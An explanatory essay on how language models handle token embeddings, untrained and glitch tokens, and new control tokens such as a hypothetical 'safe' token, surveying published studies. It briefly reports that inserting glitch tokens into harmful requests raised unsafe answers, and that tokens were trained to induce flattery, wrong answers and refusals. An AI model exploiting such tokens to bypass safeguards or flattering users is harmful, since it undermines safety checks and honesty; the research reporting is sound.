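| LAMBADA (predict the last word of a passage) | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% |

The fixed codes work, but learned vectors are better on all three tests. Each model had only one training run, so the differences among the four variants could be chance. In a smaller study with three runs per type, fixed codes predicted text slightly better than learned vectors, but the margin was smaller than the spread between runs.

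Meaning therefore doesn't have to be in the input table. In an ordinary model some of it is there, as the circle of months in trained vectors shows, but the layers can build most of the meaning from inputs that only distinguish one token from another. These models kept a trained output table with about 100 million numbers, so they still had one learned vector for every token. The experiments show that a model can do without learned *input* vectors, but not that it can do without learned vectors altogether.

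Sixteen bits allow 65,536 codes, of which 16,384 are unused. A developer could assign one of these to a new "safe" token, and the model could immediately distinguish it from every other token. Bochkov points out that learning how to use the new token is a separate operation. The developer can therefore either train the token's input vector so that the existing layers respond to it usefully, or keep the vector fixed and train the layers.

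### Defining a word in the prompt

A model can also use a new word without any training if the prompt defines it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tried this informally by giving the model a definition of a made-up word, such as "Gigamuru", and asking for a sentence that used it.

*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can reason with a new word defined in the prompt. It adapts puzzles in which one word determines what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. *WinoDict* replaces the deciding word with an invented one and puts a dictionary definition in the prompt. Models at the time did far worse on these versions than on the original puzzles. Today's models are much stronger,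 so the result is mainly useful as a warning that repeating a definition is easier than reasoning with it.

A model can use a new word defined in its prompt without any change to its weights. Suppose the prompt defines "plorin" as "very large". When "plorin" appears later, attention can bring in information from the definition, making the hidden state there more like the one "large" would have produced. Next-token training favours this ability because documents that define a term usually go on to use it in that sense. For example, if a contract defines "the Premises" in its first clause, a model can predict later clauses better by using that definition.

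The model must already have learned to use the words in the definition. If the prompt defined "plorin" only with other invented words, attention would have nothing useful to add. The model must also be able to tell the new word apart from others. It can do this with an invented word made of ordinary pieces, but not with two newly added special tokens that share the average vector, even if the prompt defines one as "harmless" and the other as "harmful".

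A definition in the prompt disappears with the prompt, so the developer has to supply it every time, whereas a meaning learned in training is available in every text. The definition also gives the model only a sentence or so of information, while training adjusts the model to thousands of uses of an ordinary word, including many that no dictionary would mention. If a developer defines a "safe" token in the prompt as "the following text is harmless", it is the ordinary words of the definition that influence the model, so the developer could leave out the token and keep the sentence.

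### Is any of this meaning?

Everyone in the debate accepts that training on text gives tokens predictable effects, but they disagree about whether these effects amount to meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that they don't. It defines meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which is nearly always about something outside language. Understanding an expression means recovering that intent. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn this relation because it is given only the expressions.

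Their illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and listens to two English speakers exchange messages. It becomes very good at predicting replies, then cuts the cable and poses as one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reply with the sort of praise that followed similar messages. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with the things they refer to.

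Bender and Koller tried a similar message on GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable advice about bears. This counts against the prediction that a system trained on text must reveal its lack of understanding in such an emergency. It doesn't refute the argument itself, because the web is full of advice about bears, and a model could repeat it without connecting the word "bear" to the animal. The argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, so it applies to a text-only base model but less clearly to assistants that have learned from images or from feedback on whether their code ran.

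Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that a word's meaning depends on the objects it refers to. Many words, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", have meaning without referring to any object. Even "postage stamp" doesn't refer to a fixed set of objects. A stamp could be made of glass, exist only online, or be a pheromone used by intelligent ants, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts.

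These relations leave traces in text, because people who have the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They conclude that researchers can't tell whether a model has meanings from its training data or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. One study they cite found that a text-only model had recovered much of the structure of colour space. They accept that such a model lacks some of what people know, such as what a coconut looks like, but they treat reference to objects as one optional part of a word's role.

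However, relations between concepts can't determine what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone there studied chemistry, its inhabitants would have said the same things about "water" as people on Earth. The word would have had the same relations to other words but referred to a different substance.

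Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a word's reference comes from its history of use. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel did. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. Although his only belief about Peano fits Gödel, the name still refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. By contrast, ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not have said anything.

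A language model's training text comes from the same community as Luke's sentence. If that community's history was enough for Luke's words to refer, a model's lack of contact with the world does not by itself show that its words fail to refer. The model must also belong to the community in the relevant sense, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, and the philosopher Gary Ostertag, among others, denies that models have one. Their conclusion also covers only the model's words, which could refer even if the model itself never refers to anything, just as a name on a printed page can refer to a person.

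*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What the dispute changes for control tokens

The claim that a "safe" token reduces harmful text doesn't depend on any of this. A developer can test it by generating text from the same prompts with and without the token and counting the harmful results. Bender and Koller's octopus could pass the same test, because if one of the islanders always sent a particular signal before a friendly message, the octopus would learn to predict friendly words after it.

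The dispute matters for claims about what the model is doing. A developer who says that the model understands the token as a request, or that it disobeys the token when it produces harmful text anyway, is assuming that the model can grasp communicative intent, which Bender and Koller deny. The measured rate of harmful text would be the same whether or not they are right.

The question of whether the token works on kinds of harm missing from its training examples is harder to classify. Someone who accepts conceptual role theory might expect it to work if the model has linked the token to a general concept of harm, while someone who thinks the model has only learned surface patterns would expect it to fail. The developer can test both guesses by experiment without deciding who is right about meaning.

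A control token could refer to harmless text without making the model produce it. Suppose Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a word's history can determine what it refers to, and a developer's labelling makes the token refer to harmless text. The model could still have learned to associate the token with something else, just as Luke's word referred to Peano even though everything he believed about Peano was wrong. If most of the documents labelled "safe" were recipes, the token would make recipes more likely, whatever it referred to.

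## What happens to a token the training data never contained

A token that appears in no training text can't become associated with harmlessness or anything else. Many models have such tokens. Developers often reserve special tokens so that others can fine-tune the model later without changing its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo counted 1,542 untrained special tokens in AI21's Jamba model. A developer who wants a "safe" token could use one of these instead of adding a new row to the embedding table. Other tokens go untrained by accident, when the text used to build the tokenizer differs from the text used to train the model.

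### The output vector

In the earlier example with "tea" and "coffee", "Tuesday" was an untrained token because it never came next. After two steps, its output vector had moved from zero to (−0.19, 0) and its probability had fallen from 0.25 to 0.20. Each step subtracts from the vector the hidden state multiplied by the token's probability and the learning rate. Over a whole training run, the vector therefore moves away from an average of the model's hidden states, weighted by the probability the model gave the token in each context.

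The pushes that lower an unseen token's score weaken as its probability falls. In a vocabulary of 50,000, each token starts with a probability of about 0.00002. Once a token's score has dropped by 10 relative to the rest, its probability has fallen by a factor of about 22,000.

A model learns never to predict the untrained tokens in its vocabulary. These tokens all get almost the same training updates, so their output vectors end up pointing in almost the same direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model learns to keep a constant component in its hidden states that gives these tokens very low scores in every context. If a developer picked two untrained reserved tokens to stand for "safe" and "harmful", their output vectors would not usefully distinguish one from the other.

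### The input vector

In a model with separate tables, only weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, changes an untrained token's input vector. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies the vector by 1 − 0.0003 × 0.1 = 0.99997. If the learning rate stays constant, about *e*⁻³, or 5%, of the vector's original length remains after 100,000 steps, and 0.01% remains after 300,000. Developers usually lower the rate during training, which slows the shrinking. If the rate averaged half of 0.0003, 22% would remain after 100,000 steps.

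Some training recipes don't apply decay to these vectors. The first version of OLMo didn't, so its untrained tokens kept their random starting values. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to weights that the model used in the current step, so a token that never appears also keeps its starting values. OLMo v1.7 applies decay to the whole table, and Land and Bartolo found that the input vectors of its untrained tokens were close to zero.

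In a model that uses the same table for input and output vectors, the training updates that make a missing token unlikely also change its input vector. The layers then receive similar vectors for all tokens in a prompt that were missing from the training data.

### Why the token still has an effect

The layers apply the same calculations to any vector they receive, whether or not training shaped it. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, the output vector for "door" was (2, 0) and the one for "and" was (1, 1). Suppose an untrained token has the random input vector (0.3, −0.2), and attention adds it to a later hidden state. The score for "door" rises by 0.6 and the score for "and" by 0.1, which multiplies the odds of "door" against "and" by about 1.6. A random vector of (−0.3, 0.2) would instead multiply them by about 0.6. The vector is the same every time the token appears, so a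 developer could measure its effects, but those effects depend on numbers that a program drew at random before training.

Real input vectors have thousands of numbers. A random vector with 4,096 numbers typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 (1/√4096), positive or negative, to any direction that the layers have learned to use. It therefore weakly triggers many learned responses, and which of them matter in a given prompt depends on chance.

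Weight decay doesn't reliably remove the effect, because most current models rescale each vector to a standard length before it enters an attention or feed-forward component. Suppose weight decay shrinks the numbers in an input vector from a typical size of 0.02 to 0.001 during training. The model then divides them by the square root of the sum of their average square and a small constant, often 0.00001, which prevents division by zero. The rescaled vector has about 30% of the standard length, although weight decay left only 5% of the original.

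Even an input vector of zero changes the calculation. Attention gives each earlier position a score and turns the scores into weights with softmax, so a position with a score of zero still gets some weight. If two positions have scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding a third position that has a score of 0 and adds no information lowers those weights to 0.58 and 0.21, which weakens the information from the first two positions.

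Once weight decay has shrunk all the unused input vectors to practically zero, it no longer matters which one the developer picks. Reserved tokens for "safe" and "harmful" would have the same effect on the text.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered by accident what such tokens do in practice. They had sorted the token vectors of OpenAI's GPT models into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster to see what its members had in common. The same few odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of them were among the closest tokens to the centre of the entire vocabulary.

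When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". A version of GPT-3 answered similar requests with evasions, unrelated words and insults. For " guiActiveUn" it wrote "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, even on the setting that always picks the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was chosen. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT.

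Repeating an untrained token is especially hard for a model. The token's input vector doesn't help the model identify it, and training has pushed its output vector towards very low scores, so some other token gets the highest score. People now use the term "glitch tokens" for tokens that cause this kind of failure.

*SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, traced most of the strings to their sources. Several were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever larger whole numbers. The token " davidjl" probably comes from davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts there, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Other strings came from online shops, from logs of the games Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program, and from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

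These strings appeared often enough in the text used to build GPT-2's tokenizer to get their own tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest, as a "possible, partial explanation", that OpenAI then trained its models on more carefully selected text, which may have left out the sources of these strings.

A single source can put a string into the vocabulary. *Glitch Token Catalog*, a later forum post, traces GPT-2's tokens for long runs of the garbled characters "ÃÂ" to old comments on one website. Land and Bartolo found similar cases in StarCoder2, an open code model with public tokenizer data. Several of its long tokens come from one document that repeats a nonsense name to show how long a Java variable name can be.

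Other glitch tokens are leftovers from merging. When the tokenizer-building program merges two symbols into a longer one, it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has separate tokens for " practitioner" and " practitioners", so the fragment " practition" hardly ever appears by itself. *Glitch Token Catalog* reports finding this token in only 13 of 20,610 files from OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data. It appeared mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines.

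The same search found that most known glitch tokens were rare, and "EStreamFrame" didn't occur at all. But ".[", which Rumbelow and Watkins also list as a glitch token, occurred in 20,604 of the files. Strange behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a token was missing from training. The post suggests that a model also learns to ignore a token that adds no information about what follows, however common it is. This is a conjecture, but it fits the training objective, since using such a token wouldn't reduce the next-token loss.

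### Finding untrained tokens in the weights

Rumbelow and Watkins found their tokens partly by prompting, which is slow and noisy. Land and Bartolo instead use the traces that training leaves in the vectors. For models with separate tables, they list the tokens with the shortest input vectors. For models with one shared table, they average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused and list the tokens whose vectors point in the direction closest to that average. Single bytes are a convenient source of unused tokens because 13 of the 256 possible bytes never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding.

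They then test the top 2% of each list with three prompts that make the token easy to repeat. One prompt shows a device repeating the token about 20 times, then asks for it again. They count a token as confirmed if the model always gives it a probability below 1%.

OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their lists with real token counts. The vectors reflected how often each token had occurred, from tokens that never appeared to extremely common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible OLMo tokens and confirmed 191. The top 993 tokens on their list included 175 of those 191 (92%), so the method misses few tokens that the prompts would catch.

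In most of the models examined, the confirmed tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. This may be an underestimate for models with many such tokens. In Qwen1.5-32B, for example, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed the test, so more tokens outside the top 2% would probably have failed too.

Because several models reuse the same tokenizer, the results also show how much the training data matters:

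| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |

GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer matches its training data, has very few tokens confirmed as under-trained. OLMo uses the same tokenizer with different data and has many more. Similarly, Phi-2 and GPT-J use GPT-2's tokenizer and have more than GPT-2, although the GPT-J figure may include some of the 143 dummy tokens that its developers added to round out the vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, so the same token can be untrained in one model and at least slightly trained in another.

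A token can also fail the repetition test even though it works as intended. Jamba's start-of-text marker has clearly trained vectors, but the model never gives it a probability above about 0.00000001, because it appears only as input. The same would happen to a control token that developers place only at the start of the input, where the model never has to predict it. The token could change the text that follows, even though the model would find it almost impossible to write.

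A special token may have been trained even if nobody meant to use it. The "mask" token, for example, evidently occurred in the training data of many models, so it would carry associations from code and tutorials. A developer who wants to reuse a reserved token should therefore check its vectors first.

### GlitchPatch and the wider definition

Glitch tokens are still a problem in current models. In *GlitchPatch*, a preprint from October 2026, Tang, Qi and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten models on three tasks: repeating the token's text exactly, spelling it character by character, and counting its characters. They call a token a glitch token if the model fails any of the three. By this definition, 22,026 entries in Llama-3.1-8B (17.17%) and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B (11.86%) are glitch tokens.

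These figures don't mean that a sixth of Llama's vocabulary is untrained. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 untrained tokens, or 0.4%, in the closely related Llama 3 8B. A model can also fail to count the characters in a token it has seen millions of times, because it receives the token as a single number without its spelling. About a quarter of the Llama tokens and a fifth of the Qwen tokens failed only the counting task.

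Tang and colleagues reply that the models counted correctly for at least 80% of each vocabulary, so the failures are specific to particular tokens and not just a general weakness at counting. This is a fair point, but a trained token can also be hard to count because it is long or unusual. They also show that the ranking of repair methods stays the same when they drop the counting task. This supports their comparison of the methods, but it doesn't show that the totals are counts of untrained tokens.

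On the repetition test alone, 11,733 of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens (9.1%) still fail. This test is much easier to fail than Land and Bartolo's because the prompt gives no series of examples to copy and the answer must match byte for byte. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space when they repeat text in quotation marks, even for normal tokens, so some well-trained tokens may fail only because of a missing space.

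Llama-3.1-70B provides further evidence. It has the same tokenizer as the 8B model and comes from the same release, but only 15,878 of its tokens failed, so at least 6,148 tokens failed in the 8B model and passed in the 70B model. Missing training text can hardly explain this unless Meta trained the two models on very different data. The smaller model was probably worse at the tasks.

Many of the failures probably involve word fragments. Rumbelow and Watkins had already separated 133 "truly weird" tokens from 241 "merely confused" ones. The merely confused tokens include "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", and "ignty", which it repeated as "sovereignty". ChatGPT had evidently learned to use these tokens in training, but almost always as part of a longer word, so it completed the word.

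### Replacing a token with pieces of the same string

*GlitchPatch* describes a repair for faulty tokens that doesn't change the model or its tokenizer. A token's text can usually also be spelled with other tokens from the vocabulary. For each faulty token, the method searches for sequences that spell the same text using only tokens that passed the tests. It ranks these sequences by how reliably the model handles their tokens, tries up to eight of them in full prompts, and keeps the best one if it passes further checks. When the faulty token later appears in a prompt, the program replaces its number with the numbers of the tokens in the chosen sequence, which leaves the text unchanged.

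Tang and colleagues tried the simpler approach of deleting the merges that create faulty tokens, but this made matters worse because the tokenizer builds many normal tokens from faulty ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, it needs the faulty token "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure". Deleting the merge that creates "rastructure" splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on that word. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting all such merges repaired 36.82% of the faulty tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones, so the total number of failures rose.

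*GlitchPatch* repaired an average of 85.10% of the faulty tokens across the ten models, ranging from 80.50% to 91.04%. It broke no normal tokens, since it never replaces them. The repair rate may be somewhat too high, because the prompts used to choose the pieces test the same three skills as the final prompts, in different words. In the five models tested on other tasks, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. These tasks included answering questions about something whose name contains a faulty token and copying a whole sentence.

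A successful repair doesn't show that the original token was untrained, because shorter pieces are easier to spell and count even when the model has learned the longer token well. But this can't fully explain why repairs work, because replacing each token with single characters or bytes repaired only about half of the tokens in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it. Repair seems to require pieces that the model has learned to use together.

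Tang and colleagues also put faulty tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of these requests, and to 6.1% after the repair. Because an untrained token's effect is arbitrary, one that a developer labels "safe" might make harmful answers more likely, and the developer would find out only by testing it.

### Absent tokens and absent strings

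The repair works because a model can learn a string without being trained on the token that stands for it. A token is absent from the training data if its vocabulary number never came up, even if the text contained the same string split into other tokens. The string is absent only if that sequence of characters never appeared in the text at all.

A token can be absent from the training data even when the text it represents is common. Stability AI built StableLM2 with a tokenizer that had tokens for multi-digit numbers, such as "100", but changed it to split every number into single digits, which left the multi-digit tokens untrained. Similarly, Cohere manually added over 1,400 emoji tokens for its Command R models, but the tokenizer never produces them. The models can still learn about an emoji from the other tokens that encode it, but the emoji's own token stays untrained.

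What a model learns about a string is tied to the tokens that represented the string in training. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, which is a single faulty token in one model. When they asked about it, the model described a game about building forts. When they wrote "fort awesome", which gives two normal tokens, the model correctly described the icon library. *GlitchPatch* got the relevant answer without the space by replacing the single token with pieces. The model had the information, but the token for the full name didn't retrieve it.

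Unlike a token the training data never contained, an invented word such as "plorin" is a new string made of pieces with trained vectors. If "plorin" had its own new token, the model would represent it with an arbitrary vector instead of the trained ones.

Some tokens have no trained alternative. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the faulty tokens, mostly single bytes and very short strings, can't be built from other vocabulary entries. Special tokens also lack an alternative because their names are only labels in the tokenizer. *GlitchPatch* leaves them alone, since breaking a marker into ordinary text would change its function.

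A new special token named "safe" is absent from the training data, but the string "safe" is common there, and its ordinary token has a well-trained vector. A developer could therefore use the ordinary word in the prompt instead of the special token. But a plain-text label carries the word's other senses, and any user can type it. To avoid these drawbacks, the developer has to keep the special token and train it, which is possible even after pretraining.

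## Teaching a new token to a finished model

An untrained token has an arbitrary effect, but a developer can train it to have a useful one after pretraining. The developer adds the token to the tokenizer, adds a row for it to each vector table, and fills those rows with starting values. They then train the rows on text that uses the token, and either train the rest of the model too or leave it frozen.

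### Starting values

Starting a new token's embedding at small random numbers can break the model before any further training begins. In *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, John Hewitt adds three Tolkien names to the smallest GPT-2 this way and gives it the prompt "Dogs are great because they are". The model continues with "Aragorn" four times, then "Frodo", then "Aragorn" again.

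The problem arises in the output table, where a new token with a very short vector gets a score close to zero whatever the hidden state. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so pretraining can leave all the existing scores far below zero without affecting any prediction. If all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens had a score of −30, a new token with a score of 0 would get a probability above 0.99999999. The larger GPT-2 that Hewitt tested does not have this problem.

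Starting the new token's vector at the average of all the existing vectors avoids the problem. Its score is then the average of the existing scores. The exponential of an average is never greater than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality), so with *n* existing tokens, the new token's probability is at most 1/(*n* + 1). For GPT-2 that is about 0.00002. The bound holds for any prompt that doesn't contain the new token.

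By default, the *resize_token_embeddings* function sets each new token's embedding to this average plus a little random noise, so "safe" and "harmful" tokens would start out almost identical.

This default does no damage, but it contains no information about the new token. If the token stands for a string that the old tokenizer could already split into pieces, the pieces are a better source. Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Initialization Loss*, added 25,600 Hindi tokens to an NVIDIA model with 30 billion weights and compared more than 20 starting values. They then trained all the weights, and measured the loss on held-out Hindi text after 50 steps:

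| Starting value | Loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Average of the whole vocabulary | 5.53 |
| Average of the existing Hindi tokens | 4.74 |
| Weighted average of five similar tokens, found with another model's vectors | 3.22 |
| Average of the new token's own pieces | 2.81 |
| The same, with separate adjustments for input and output vectors | 2.72 |

One of the adjustments in the last row rescales the input vectors to a normal length, because averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71 instead of 1. This rescaling helped, but rescaling the output vectors as well raised the loss before training from 7.4 to 17.6, probably because longer output vectors inflate the new tokens' scores. The best method instead gave longer pieces more weight in the output average.

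The default method took about 321 steps to reach the loss that the best method reached in 50. More training narrows the gap. On a Hindi multiple-choice test, the best method led by 25 points after 500 steps and by 6 after 3,500. If the developer has enough text to train on, a poor starting value mostly makes training take longer.

### Learning from how the model reads the pieces

Kaplan and colleagues found that the meaning of a split word such as "palatable" ("pal", "at", "able") comes mostly from the model's layers. Averaging the input vectors of the pieces therefore misses most of it.

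In *Token Distillation*, Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) learn a new token's input vector from the model's hidden states. For example, they run the model on a sentence that contains "palatable" as three pieces and record the hidden states at the positions after the word. They then replace the pieces with the new token, run the model again, and adjust the token's input vector to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of hidden states. All other weights stay fixed. With at most 25 short snippets per word, they could train 2,500 new tokens on one GPU in under ten minutes.

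To test the vectors, the researchers added biomedical terms to eight models as new tokens and asked the models to define them. A larger model marked each definition as right or wrong. With random vectors, 0.1% of the definitions were correct. This rose to 18.6% when each new vector was the average of the vectors for the term's original pieces, 59.4% when the new vectors were trained on ordinary next-token prediction, and 74.4% when they were trained by distillation. Given the original pieces instead of the new tokens, the models scored 95.8%, so even the distilled vectors lost some of the terms' meaning.

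The distillation figure includes a complete failure in one of the two models that use the same table for input and output. A new vector grew so long that the model generated that token all the time. Adding a small share of next-token loss fixed this and raised the average to 83.3%. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) trains the new vectors to match the original model's predicted probabilities instead of its hidden states. Dobler and colleagues also tried matching probabilities and found that it made little difference.

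Distillation can't train an output vector for the new token, because the original model never predicts that token. A control token that appears only in prompts doesn't need an output vector. The developer can leave it out of the output table, or fill its row with zeros if the software expects one. But in a model like the smallest GPT-2, a row of zeros would make the model generate the new token endlessly, as it did with "Aragorn".

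These methods give a token the meaning of a string. A "safe" token should instead have a particular effect on the text, so the developer has to train it on examples of that effect.

### Prompt tuning

The way to teach a finished model a new token that takes the least compute is to freeze the model and train only the token's input vector. This vector has a few thousand numbers, in a model that may have billions of weights.

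In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) established this approach with Google's T5 models. They placed a series of trained vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the input. These vectors have no entries in the vocabulary, but the model's layers process them like the input vectors of ordinary tokens. T5 with a soft prompt did far better than GPT-3 with written examples in its prompt. Soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning in small models but caught up with it as models grew to billions of weights.

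According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to fine-tuning methods that train few weights, training only the added vectors became comparable to training the whole model only at around 10 billion weights. The largest T5, with 11 billion, scored the same on a set of language-understanding tests with 5 trained vectors as with 150. The big model probably already had most of what the tests required, and a few vectors were enough to bring it out, because 30 times as many should have helped if the vectors were storing the skill.

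### Neologism learning

*Neologism learning* trains a single vector for a new word that people can use in ordinary sentences, unlike a soft prompt, which is tied to one task and isn't part of the language. Hewitt and two co-authors proposed the method in a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model with about 4 billion weights.

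They took 700 questions from a public instruction dataset and added "Give me a [new token] answer" to each. A stronger model wrote answers with the desired trait, which gave 2,100 training examples per token. Each example also included an answer in Gemma's default style. The loss was lower when the new token's vector made the desired answer more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the default one.

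They scored each token by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the short training examples averaged 90.

| Trait | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% |
| Flattery | 103% |
| Wrong answers | 103% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% |
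| Refusals | 95% |
| Long answers | 36% |

Long answers are the exception. A detailed written request for length closed only 39% of the gap, so the vector may have been limited by how much this small model will write.

These results were measured with the exact phrasing used in training. Across five of the traits, the tokens closed 101% of the gap with that phrasing but only 75% with other phrasings. Training on sixteen phrasings, six of them negated ("Give me a not … answer"), and for about ten times as many steps raised the 75% to 96%. A developer who wants a "safe" token to work wherever it appears should therefore vary the text around it in training.

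Ten examples in the prompt, with no training, closed only 46% of the gap in Gemma but 86% in the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of weights added inside the layers. The new words did better with the same data and settings. But settings that suit one vector may not suit thousands of times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better with settings chosen for it.

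*Concept Tokens* (2026) trained a token's vector using only definitions of a concept. For "hallucination", meaning made-up facts in a model's answers, asserting the token in a prompt increased the behaviour, and negating the token reduced it. In a language-teaching test, putting all the definitions in the prompt had a stronger effect than the token, but the model often ignored its other instructions, such as to ask a follow-up question.

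### What the models wrote about their new words

Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma what its new words meant. Gemma defined the single-sentence token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and gave "lack" as a synonym. The etymology is made up, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to the prompt cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4.

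Most of the synonyms were much weaker, and some seem to come from the vector's starting value. The vector for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The vector for overusing "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these closed more than 5% of the gap. The trained vectors had apparently kept enough of their old meaning that Gemma's synonyms reflected it instead of the new behaviour.

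Longer descriptions did better. The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each token, had a Gemini model condense the replies into one instruction, and used that instruction in place of the token. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the tokens themselves. Some replies displayed the trait as well as describing it, so the result doesn't show that Gemma can accurately describe its tokens. For example, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based an instruction partly on how often Gemma wrote "like".

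### Steering tokens

Neologism learning requires a collection of answers that show the desired behaviour. If the model already follows a written instruction for that behaviour, its own predictions when given that instruction can serve as the target instead. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained tokens this way for 15 behaviours that a program can check: five languages, several word-count ranges, three capitalisation styles and a few sentence counts.

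The method runs one frozen model twice. As the teacher, the model reads a question followed by a written instruction, such as "Why can't penguins fly? Answer in Spanish." As the student, it reads the same question followed only by the new token. Both then process the same Spanish answer, and at each position the training program compares their predictions for the next token:

loss = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) log [ *P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*) ]

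Here *P* is the teacher's probability for token *v*, and *Q* is the student's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions match. Suppose the teacher gives "Los" a probability of 0.8 and "The" 0.2, while the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln 0.22, or about 1.36. If training moves the student to 0.7 and 0.3 by changing only the new token's vector, the loss falls to about 0.03.

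Radevski and colleagues divided all the scores by 10 before applying softmax. This turns the teacher's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.53 and 0.47, so the student has to match the less likely tokens as well as the top one. They started each new token's vector as the average of the vectors for the words in its instruction. They used 50,000 prompts per behaviour and wrote each instruction in ten different ways so that the token wouldn't copy one wording. On single behaviours with Qwen3-8B, the tokens worked in 92.0% of cases and the written instructions in 91.7%.

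### Combining tokens

People usually want several things at once, such as a short answer in German. Hewitt and colleagues found that combining two of their new words in one prompt closed only 52% of the gap after training on a single phrasing, and 76% after training on many.

Radevski and colleagues trained an extra token that joins two behaviour tokens when placed between them, as "and" would. The teacher is given both written instructions, and the student is given the two behaviour tokens with the joining token between them. The model and the behaviour tokens stay frozen, so training changes only the joining token. A penalty on its cosine similarity to the behaviour tokens makes it less likely to become another version of one of them.

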